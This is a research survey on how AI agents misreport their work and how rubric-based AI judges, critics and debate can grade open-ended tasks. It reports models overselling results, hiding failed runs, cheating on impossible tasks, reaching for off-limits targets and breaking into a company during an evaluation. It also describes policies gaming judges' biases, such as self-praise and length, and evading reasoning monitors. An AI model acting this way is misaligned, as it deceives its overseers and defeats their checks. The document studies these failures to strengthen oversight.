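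But the question itself may have prompted the model to look, in which case it had not been hiding anything. Such questions can also suggest to a model that there is a problem when there isn't. When Greenblatt asked for a review of some work that had no problem, the model took the request as a hint that there was one and kept asking him where it was. A fair test would put the same question to models that had finished their work properly and count how many confessed anyway. Opus 4.5 also agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop, but Greenblatt thinks a model's explanation of its motives is worth little more than another AI's reading of the same log.

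The Opus 4.7 result is better evidence. The model cheated less when told not to, so it must be able to do otherwise, and inability cannot account for most of its cheating. Some of the cheating may still be misunderstanding, because without the instruction the model might think the assignment is to pass the tests by any means. Apollo's result also fits poorly with inability. If models claimed success only because they failed to notice that a task was impossible, the more capable GPT-5.5 should have made fewer false claims than GPT-5.4, but it made about four times as many.

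Honest mistakes should sometimes make work look worse than it is, but Greenblatt almost never saw a model say that it might have done a poor job. The parts that models skipped were usually the ones they were most likely to get wrong and that a program could not easily check. When models did admit failure, they blamed something outside their control or called the task impossible when it probably wasn't. One would expect this pattern from training that rewards the appearance of success, although nobody has counted how often models' errors make their work look worse.

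None of this shows what training contributed. To find out, researchers have to change the reward and see whether the behaviour changes, as Wen and colleagues did. A similar experiment today would train two copies of a current model on the same long projects, one with ordinary grading and the other with slow expert review, and compare their reports. It would be expensive, but it would give better evidence about the effect of training than anecdotes do.

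Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. On Wen and colleagues' own model, which wrote misleading programs, it did little better than chance. The detector may be weak. The small model may also have had no internal representation that its programs were wrong, and may have just learned a style of programming that got approved.

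### The newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, the company's latest model, in coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty. Misrepresentation included false claims to have completed something, checked it, or used a tool. In another test, the models needed a search tool that was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. Both comparisons were made at maximum reasoning effort.

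OpenAI also used some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The testers planted a second string, easier to reach but off limits, in the system that runs the test. Sol seriously tried to get the second string in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never tried, even though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI says that it did not train Astra on traps designed to resemble this one, though it does penalise cheating in other tasks.

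The test shows less about how Astra behaves in ordinary work. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the gap between the models is much smaller in realistic settings, and argues that OpenAI has been suppressing particular bad behaviours without fixing their common cause. In simulated office work, OpenAI measured the rate of outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Under the default rules, the rate fell from 8.0% for Sol to 3.0% for Astra. Without those rules, it fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, a larger improvement than the post suggests.

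Another possible explanation for the uneven results is that some tests target failures Sol was already known for. Sol does especially badly on these tests, so almost any successor would look much better. Sol may also be a weak baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* says GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. According to the LessWrong post, however, the number of flags at the two lowest severity levels hardly changed, and quiet omissions and overselling may well belong there. The monitor also looked for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, where OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information, so some of the fall could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI lists the limits of monitoring,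 and signs that the model recognises tests, as reasons for caution.

Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model at the time of its release. When it monitored the model's use inside the company, fewer than 0.01% of outputs contained attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain improper access to a service. The model made these attempts to finish the user's task, not to pursue some other goal. This figure is consistent with the 45% on impossible tasks because most everyday tasks are possible, a single task can involve many outputs, and leaving a failed experiment out of a report would not count as one of these attempts.

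In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. He was more confident of progress on early stopping than on overselling. His forecast is for tasks that are as hard for future models as his current tasks are for today's models. This matters because a model that gets better at a fixed set of tasks can look more honest without having changed its habits. Tests with impossible tasks avoid this problem because no model can get better at them.

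Greenblatt thinks it very likely that similar behaviour will persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't help, and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. He finds that current models barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks of this kind. Astra's results don't yet count against his prediction, because OpenAI had to know what had happened to tell that a model had misreported its code or hidden a broken search tool, and there may be nobody who knows this on the work Greenblatt has in mind.

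## Can AI judges and written rubrics grade such work reliably?

AI judges can grade open-ended work well enough that training on their grades improves it, and in one study human experts confirmed the improvement. But training also teaches models to exploit flaws in the grading. The judge may credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, or it may correctly apply written criteria that leave out something important. A stronger judge can't fix the second problem.

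### From criteria to a reward

The simplest AI judge reads a task and an answer and gives a mark from 1 to 10, which becomes the reward. A rubric replaces this single mark with a list of smaller questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the company Scale AI, used these steps:

1. A strong language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, with a reference answer as a guide.
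2. It labels each criterion by importance. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and one about avoiding a common error 0.9.
3. The policy writes 16 answers to the question.
4. The judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
5. The weighted share of criteria met becomes the answer's reward.

If cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight, the reward is

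r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

In one variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives one overall mark. This did best in most of the tests, but makes it harder to see where a score came from.

The reports below describe the failed experiment discussed earlier, in which four runs showed no gain, one showed a small gain and one crashed. The hollow report presents only the favourable run. The short honest report gives all five results and mentions the crash, but adds nothing else. The criteria are invented, and the weights are those of Gunjal and colleagues.

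| Criterion | Weight | Hollow report | Short honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the hypothesis and method | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives numerical results | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the method with a baseline | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses limitations | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Proposes follow-up experiments | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids conclusions that the runs don't support | 0.9 | No | Yes |
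| **Reward** | | **0.80** | **0.78** |

The hollow report scores higher than the honest one even though the judge caught its false conclusion. A judge that sees only the report would probably miss that error too and give a reward of 1.00. An honest report with two more paragraphs would also earn 1.00, so this rubric doesn't penalize honesty, but it gives the policy no incentive to be honest.

### Who measured the gains?

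Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. It scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than the same model trained on plain 1–10 marks on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. It scored 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

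GPT-4o mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the 31% gain could come from learning what that particular judge scores highly. The science test largely avoids this problem because it has an answer key, but the gain there was much smaller.

In a further test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the plain marks led to a score of 23.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer raised this to 32.0%, and those it wrote with one raised it to 35.9%, slightly more than the physicians' rubrics (34.8%). A good reference answer therefore seems to matter more than who writes the criteria, but there is no reference answer for research that nobody has done yet.

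Some developers have the model being trained judge its own answers. Kimi's announcement of its K2 model gives writing a research report as a typical example of a task that a program can't verify. For such tasks, K2 compares pairs of its own answers using general rubrics, rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and criteria that people wrote for particular tasks. The developers keep retraining K2's judging on problems with checkable answers, hoping the skill carries over to tasks without them. The finished model's benchmark scores reflect all of its training, so they don't isolate the effect of this step.

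A model's own criteria for judging its work can be informative. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model improved at reasoning when its only reward came from rubrics it had proposed itself. When random numbers replaced the rubric scores, the model did not improve, and its performance dropped suddenly after about 200 steps.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-judging method whose results human experts checked. A language model read published papers and extracted research goals, each with ten criteria for a good plan. The model being trained, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan using the criteria and a reference solution, which made grading easier than planning. The grader counted a criterion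 as met only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared the model's plans for 100 goals from before and after training. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts usually found the new plans sounder, but they found them more feasible in only 36% of comparisons. This is good evidence that rubric training can improve work that is hard to evaluate, but nobody carried out the plans, so it shows only that experts expected them to work better.

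### Overfitting the rubric

Goel and colleagues also found that the improvement ended after about 120 training steps, when the scores from the policy's own grader kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger outside model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. The researchers used the version from step 100. A company training the world's best model has no stronger model to use as a check, and Goel and colleagues say it would need human experts to decide when to stop.

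Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the same problem in more detail. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models from different companies regraded the answers using the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but all three panel models rejected.

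With the weak judge, the share of the policy's new credits that were false rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, the score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the share of false credits stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

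The judges gave false credit in three ways, all about equally common. They accepted an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to those from the original model, once with the rubrics and once without. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

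When rated without rubrics on a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. One explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% depended on checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention, but impossible to list every way it could mislead. The researchers did not retrain the model with different weights, so this explanation rests on a correlation.

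The panel's preference for the original model could be a mistake, but length bias can't explain it. AI judges usually prefer longer answers, and here they chose the shorter ones.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Goel and colleagues, whose experts preferred the trained model. Goel's team limited each plan to 750 words, used guidelines for finding flaws, and stopped training early, and these precautions may explain the difference. The two studies also used different tasks and evaluators, and nobody has tested which differences matter. I expect the word limit matters a lot, because it makes the model choose what to include instead of covering every possible criterion.

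### What training does to a judge's biases

The best-known bias of AI judges is a preference for longer answers. Goel and colleagues point out that rubrics make this bias worse, because a longer answer is more likely to meet more of the criteria by chance. Judges also tend to favour flattery and answers that include praise of their own quality, and some models rate their own writing above comparable writing by others.

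A judge's bias does harm when it favours features that the policy can produce more of. A bias that affects every answer equally is harmless, because adding one point to every score leaves the same answers above average. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly notes that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant and cannot make them rise while quality falls.

To watch this happen, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge. They added 0.5 to the score of any answer that contained a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, a phrase of blessing, or self-praise. This bonus was large, since a score above 0.5 without it counted as success. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bias on an instruction-following dataset and a healthcare dataset.

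The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases. Self-praise did the most damage. Ordinary rubric training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that an AI judge also grades, the scores of some models that had learned to exploit a bias hardly fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models' tricks raised their scores with that judge too.

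The policy exploited some biases much sooner than others. On the instruction task, it began exploiting the favoured words around step 116 and self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was more common in bad ones. A feature that accompanies good work becomes more common along with it, and the policy then learns to produce the feature because it is rewarded by itself. If this holds for research reports, tidy summaries and sections on limitations would be among the first features to lose their value as evidence of quality, since good reports usually have them.

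In the two cases without exploitation, the researchers think the favoured feature was too rare for the policy to find in time. With longer training, the policy might have found it. Judges can also fail more completely. In a Google DeepMind experiment on debate, covered later, a training run that relied only on a judge collapsed.

### Better judges, more evidence and several model families

In Mahmoud's experiments, a stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated without rubrics, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but the original models still won most comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measured how likely the policy was, without seeing the rubric, to write the answers it had written with the rubric in view. That likelihood stopped rising at about the time the panel's rubric score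 peaked. Developers can use it to detect when the policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not to detect that the rubric is incomplete.

Programs can check some criteria instead of an AI judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a program check a criterion when the program can extract the relevant part of the answer and compare it with a known target, and has a language model judge the rest. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which a mixture of program-checked and rubric rewards did better than either alone. Checking criteria by program gives the AI judge fewer chances to make mistakes, but the criteria left to it are the hardest to judge.

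On long projects, the judge can read the whole record of what the policy did. With the full record of the failed experiment, for example, a judge could see the five runs that the hollow report left out. The judge in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) must ignore whether the run seems to have succeeded. If it finds a violation, it must give the step number and quote the step word for word.

The quotation rule mainly prevents false accusations. A judge that finds nothing wrong doesn't have to quote anything, and if the policy skipped some of the work, there is no faulty step to quote. I think judges should also have to quote evidence for each criterion they mark as met, which would address the cases where Mahmoud's judges credited claims that the answer never stated. Another option is to have a separate critic look for flaws for the judge.

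Judges from several model families help if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, a grader passes 60% of disguised failures, 10% of admitted ones and 90% of true successes. If an answer must instead pass three such judges, and their mistakes are independent, only 22% of disguised failures pass and the reward advantage of disguise falls from 0.30 to 0.13. However, only 73% of true successes pass. If all three judges always make the same mistakes, nothing changes. Mahmoud's weak and strong judges made a similar mix of errors, which suggests some overlap but doesn't show that the same answers fooled both. Even if the judges' mistakes usually differ, training will favour answers that fool all three.

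Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap way to use a second model. One model answers a question, and the other reads the answer and calculates how improbable it finds each token. Averaging gives a measure of surprise:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token t))

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the second model's probability for each token, given the question and the tokens before it. High surprise suggests an error, even when the first model was confident.

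The method's score is the chance that a random wrong answer causes more surprise than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the method averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. For one pair of models of about the same size, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50. The difference in ability between the two models did not predict how well the method worked on MMLU, so a weaker judge might still be useful if it is different enough. The gains on school mathematics were smaller, and on trivia questions the first model's own uncertainty sometimes worked better.

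These were short answers to problems with known solutions, and nobody was training a policy against the signal. A policy rewarded for low surprise could learn to write what the second model predicts. The problem is worse for research tasks, because a true discovery may surprise the second model as much as an error.

### Can the judge keep up?

A fixed rubric also becomes less useful during training, because even a valid criterion gives no useful feedback once every answer meets it (*EvoRubric*, 2026). *EvoRubric* trains a model to write new criteria as the policy changes. It favours criteria that separate the current answers and sets of criteria that rank the answers similarly, and it uses a frozen model to screen out invalid requirements. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy itself researches and writes the rubrics, which avoids the high cost of experts.

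Other methods revise the judge as well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Rubric ARM, which alternates between training a model that writes rubrics and training a judge that applies them, and AMARIS, which revises rubrics using a record of earlier attempts. Developers can also change the rubrics without training a new judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts, while Rubric Dropout hides a random part of the rubric at each step so that the policy doesn't always train on the same list. None of these methods can add a criterion that neither the developers nor their models have identified.

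The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a more general argument in August 2026, that adding a learned monitor to a flawed reward creates a new reward for the policy to train against. The monitor has to generalise correctly to behaviour it has never seen, and longer tasks give the policy more unusual things to try. Even if the monitor and the policy are trained against each other, the policy has an advantage, because it can get unlimited feedback by producing more attempts. The monitor learns what people want from a limited supply of human labels, and a more capable monitor would still lack any information missing from them.

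Millidge considers the reply that checking is often easier than doing, so each human label may teach the monitor more than each reward teaches the policy. He thinks this will probably work for a while and fail under enough optimisation. I think the better reply is that many current failures don't come from missing information. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Millidge notes that any competent AI judge would have said this was wrong if asked. The agents had apparently received an impossible task, with no way to object and hardly any monitoring. Developers could fix much of this long before they reach the limits he describes.

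He proposes letting the policy appeal when a task is impossible, with evidence that a separate judge can check, such as proof that a file is missing. The policy must also estimate how likely its appeal is to succeed, and its reward for the appeal depends on how accurate that estimate is. In the earlier model, rewarding every admitted failure also rewarded policies that never attempted the task. A checked appeal would excuse only unavoidable failures. He also suggests giving judges an archive of past tricks and randomly auditing some work that appears clean. He aims to make cheating harder than doing the task, which doesn't require a perfect judge.

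This reply works well for break-ins and missing files, but less well for a research plan with a subtle flaw, because a competent judge may not be able to tell whether the plan is sound.

### Who calibrates the judge when experts disagree?

Mahmoud's panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. But those graders were checking individual criteria, and people agree much more easily on whether an answer mentions a drug interaction than on whether the answer is good. Rubrics move part of the disagreement into the choice of criteria and weights. In the example above, the hollow report narrowly wins because avoiding unsupported conclusions has a weight of 0.9, but reasonable experts could also choose 1.0, where the two reports tie, or any higher weight, where the honest report wins.

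Goel's study shows that agreement on whole pieces of work can be weak. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's plan for 2. If each expert had chosen the trained model with a probability of 70%, regardless of the plans, they would have been unanimous for about 34 and 3 goals respectively. The experts may therefore have agreed that the trained model was better on average, but hardly at all on which of its plans were better than the original's. A panel of three AI judges agreed only modestly with the experts' consensus, with a kappa score of 0.30, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

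Disagreement among experts doesn't rule out training if it is random, but it makes shared errors hard to find. If experts often differ for no clear reason, the scores of a judge that consistently overrates complicated plans look like one more reasonable opinion.

Developers can still test a judge against flaws they create themselves. They could delete a control experiment from a sound report, or hide a failed run, and count how often the judge notices. Gunjal and colleagues ran a similar test on edited medical answers and found that rubrics helped judges of every size prefer the original. Such tests measure a judge's error rate only on the kinds of flaws that developers think to create.

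Another possibility, which Millidge raises for disputed cases, is to leave the attempt unresolved and not train on it. This avoids training on verdicts that are close to random, but in research and strategy it could exclude much of the work. Even if three experts voted independently and each was right 70% of the time, they would be unanimous in only 37 cases out of 100, and some of those unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

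## Do critiques help a grader find hidden flaws?

Critiques usually help graders find hidden flaws. In several experiments, graders caught more errors when a second model pointed out possible flaws, although they still missed many. But critics also report flaws that don't exist, and in a 2026 study, critics that were no better than the grader at spotting errors made no difference.

### Checking one objection instead of the whole

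A grader has to check all of a piece of work to approve it, but may have to check only one thing to confirm an objection. If a logic puzzle's solution must satisfy a hundred conditions, the grader has to check all hundred to approve an answer, but a critic can show that the answer is wrong by naming one condition that fails. In the failed experiment from earlier sections, a critic with access to the log could point out that the log contains five completed runs and the report mentions only one, and the grader could confirm this in a minute.

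A critic finding no flaw is much weaker evidence than a critic finding one, because it may have missed something. The method also requires objections that are easier to judge than the work itself. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives climate policy as a case where they may not be. How to solve climate change depends on complex economic questions, and answering those may in turn require predictions about the climate.

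Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, compared three abilities of the same model. *Generating* is writing an answer. *Discriminating* is telling whether an answer has a flaw, without saying what it is. *Critiquing* is describing the flaw so that a person can check it. They put all three on one scale by measuring the quality of the answers that each ability leads to:

- For generating, they took the average quality of a single answer.
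- For discriminating, the model wrote two answers and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed.
- For critiquing, the model wrote two answers and criticised both, and the researchers kept the one whose criticism people judged less serious.

The worrying case is a model that discriminates between good and bad answers better than it critiques them. It has some indication that an answer is bad, but its critique doesn't tell the grader what is wrong, so the grader may approve work that the model itself would mark down. A more capable model may find flaws that a weaker one misses, but greater capability may not help when critiques leave out flaws the model has already detected.

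Saunders and colleagues found this gap when models summarised texts and solved logic puzzles, but not in addition or reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap was about as wide in large models as in small ones. The gap doesn't always mean that the model detected a specific flaw and failed to report it. The model might instead give an answer a low rating because it recognises the writing style of a careless labeller.

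Newer models can also detect errors without mentioning them. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning. The models could still reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake, and the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied these unstated corrections. Training can make a model more willing to criticise. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model judged only 4% of its answers to mathematics problems wrong, when 29% were. After reinforcement learning that also rewarded its critiques, it judged 21% wrong.

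### Early experiments with summaries and code

In the main experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people read a summary of part of a text and listed as many flaws as they could. Those who also saw eight critiques by a model found about 50% more flaws, mostly minor ones. To check that the flaws were real, the researchers had other people write misleading summaries, each with a known flaw. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms to be valid when readers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the help hardly affected accuracy.

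Even with help, readers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was fairly easy, taking people at most about ten minutes. The researchers warn that the benefit might not carry over to harder work. Larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to find, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. The researchers did not know whether this would still hold if both summary writing and critiquing were trained with reinforcement learning.

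*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained with reinforcement learning to critique code. Rewarding a critic for finding real bugs is difficult if nobody knows where the bugs are, so OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT.

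CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic was also useful outside programming. The researchers ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", and asked people to review those in which it found a problem. The problem substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of these cases. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to.

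Some of the critic's objections were pure invention. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which are more thorough but contain more false claims. People who started from the critic's draft and could delete or add comments produced critiques about as thorough as the model's, with fewer invented bugs.

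Nobody knows which value of λ would produce the best policy, because testing each one would take a separate training run. McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on the improved judgements, and they warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own. They also used short pieces of code, where a critic can usually quote the faulty line. In a week-long project, the problem may lie in the interactions among many files.

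For problems with known answers, developers can filter out misleading critiques. The method in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if the model answers correctly after reading it and a second check finds it relevant and useful. For a research report with no known right answer, developers can use only the second check.

### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed and argued its case. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge heard only the proposer. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend a view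 it thought was wrong.

They measured the judge with macro-F1, which penalises a judge for giving the same verdict every time. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect",

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves them all. Its accuracy is 70%, which sounds respectable. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

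| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairings that improved, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before.

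A critic can make a judge stricter or more lenient. Opus 4.5 rejected many correct answers when it saw only the answer. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its approval of correct answers by 33.3 points and of wrong answers by 8.5 points. The same addition cut Qwen3.5-35B's approval of wrong answers by 35.0 points.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. It must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism instead of repeating it. In the two pairings that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge working alone. The critic found checking easier than solving in all five pairings, so that alone isn't enough to make it helpful.

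To see whether judges did their own checking, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the verdict was right. The three judges that benefited worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of them, with or without a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 67% to 82% without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. Qwen3-4B showed a smaller drop. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

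With only five pairings, the study can't show which condition matters more. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved, which were also the most capable, and neither held in the other two. A developer can still measure both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

The critic's benefit also depends on how well the judge does without it. The benefit fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the researchers simplified the first Qwen judge's instructions, and to 3.3 when they kept the original instructions but replaced the judge with the larger Qwen model. In both cases, the judge scored higher than before without a critic and about the same as before with one.

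In the pairings that improved, judges who saw the critic's critiques scored within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1. They mostly inherited the critic's accuracy, along with its mistakes. This was fairly safe here because the critics mainly erred by approving wrong answers and seldom made up objections. The critics had no incentive to mislead the judges.

When judges were only assigning grades, further rounds of argument added little. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. One independent critique can therefore replace a full debate for grading a single answer, and it takes less work, though rebuttals might still be useful in training.

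Elasky and colleagues did not test fuzzy tasks, but their side experiments suggest two difficulties. In a trial with mathematics problems, a critic confirmed a wrong answer after checking the arithmetic but not the proposer's interpretation of the question. In earlier work on another programming benchmark, judges who saw a debate approved 90% of the answers that failed the benchmark's tests, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the answer. The researchers blame the benchmark, because a later review found problems in 57% of its tasks, most often instructions with more than one reasonable reading. Some of the approvals counted as wrong were therefore probably right. This kind of ambiguity is normal in fuzzy tasks, so it would be hard to tell whether a critic had helped the judge or misled it.

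### Reviewers that trust the write-up

On long projects, the critic can be an agent that inspects files and runs code. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says he regularly used such reviewers. When he told one to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions of the work, it usually gave a reasonable picture of simple cases.

On harder projects, the write-ups misled the reviewers, who often overestimated how much the working model had achieved and underestimated how badly it had cheated. They were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it and what kind to expect. Occasionally they missed it even when told to look for the exact trick the model had used. Their ratings sometimes had little to do with real progress, partly because projects that cheated achieved less but looked better. Models that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions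 that led to gentler reviews.

These reviewers resemble the judges that repeated the critic's claims, except that here the critic is too trusting. Developers could withhold the write-up until the reviewer has inspected the files and recorded its own findings. This would not help a reviewer that can't tell from the files whether the work is good.

Greenblatt estimates that a mix of prompts and checks solved about 80% of one of his problems and about 50% of a related one. He tailored them to those problems and thinks a general-purpose version would have done worse. Reviewers also seemed worse at judging a project when the system running it had already used regular reviews to decide what to work on next. If he is right, work can become optimised for reviewers without any change to the model's weights. Like his other observations, these are one user's impressions.

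### A model with an incentive to fool its overseer

Critics face a harder test when the policy has a direct incentive to exploit the grader. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes such a test, in which a small model, Llama-2 7B, plays a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses.

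The overseer was a program with a deliberate flaw. A negligent overseer ignored two of the bad words, while a biased one halved the similarity between the clue and two of the bad words. In some training runs, the policy also lost reward when a flawless overseer rated it highly, so it gained by making the flawed overseer overrate it.

In the version with a critic, the policy listed the words that its clue should lead to. A second model, trained alongside the policy, raised three objections. Each objection was that the program would guess a particular bad word before one of the listed words. The overseer only had to decide whether any objection was valid.

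| Overseer | Incentive to fool it | True score without a critic | True score with a critic | Overseer's accuracy with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | No | 2.78 | 2.95 | 91% |
| Negligent | Yes | 1.73 | 2.87 | 91% |
| Biased | No | 2.69 | 2.60 | 72% |
| Biased | Yes | 1.46 | 2.40 | 65% |

The critic completely made up for negligence, but this follows from the design. An overseer that only judges objections never has to search the bad words, so it can't skip any. The biased overseer still had to compare words, which it did badly. Similarly, a critic can point a hurried reader to a missing run, but it helps much less if the reader shares a mistaken assumption with the whole field.

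The critic also led the policy to claim either all six words or none. When the policy had no good clue, it claimed none. This amounted to admitting failure, but it earned more reward than a clue the critic was likely to defeat.

A reader of the post pointed out that this game has no convincing but false objections. The best objection always names the bad word closest to the clue, and that word also determines the true score. The experiment therefore doesn't test the problem of invented bugs that McAleese and colleagues found.

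### What a critic does to the reward advantage

With the illustrative pass rates used earlier, disguising failures gives a reward advantage of 0.30. Suppose a critic exposes half of the disguised failures that would have passed, but its false alarms make the grader reject one in ten of the successes that would have passed. The pass rate then falls from 60% to 30% for disguised failures and from 90% to 81% for successes. The average reward is now 0.38 for the honest policy and 0.50 for the gaming policy, so the advantage falls to 0.12. The false alarms lower both policies' rewards by 0.036, because both succeed equally often.

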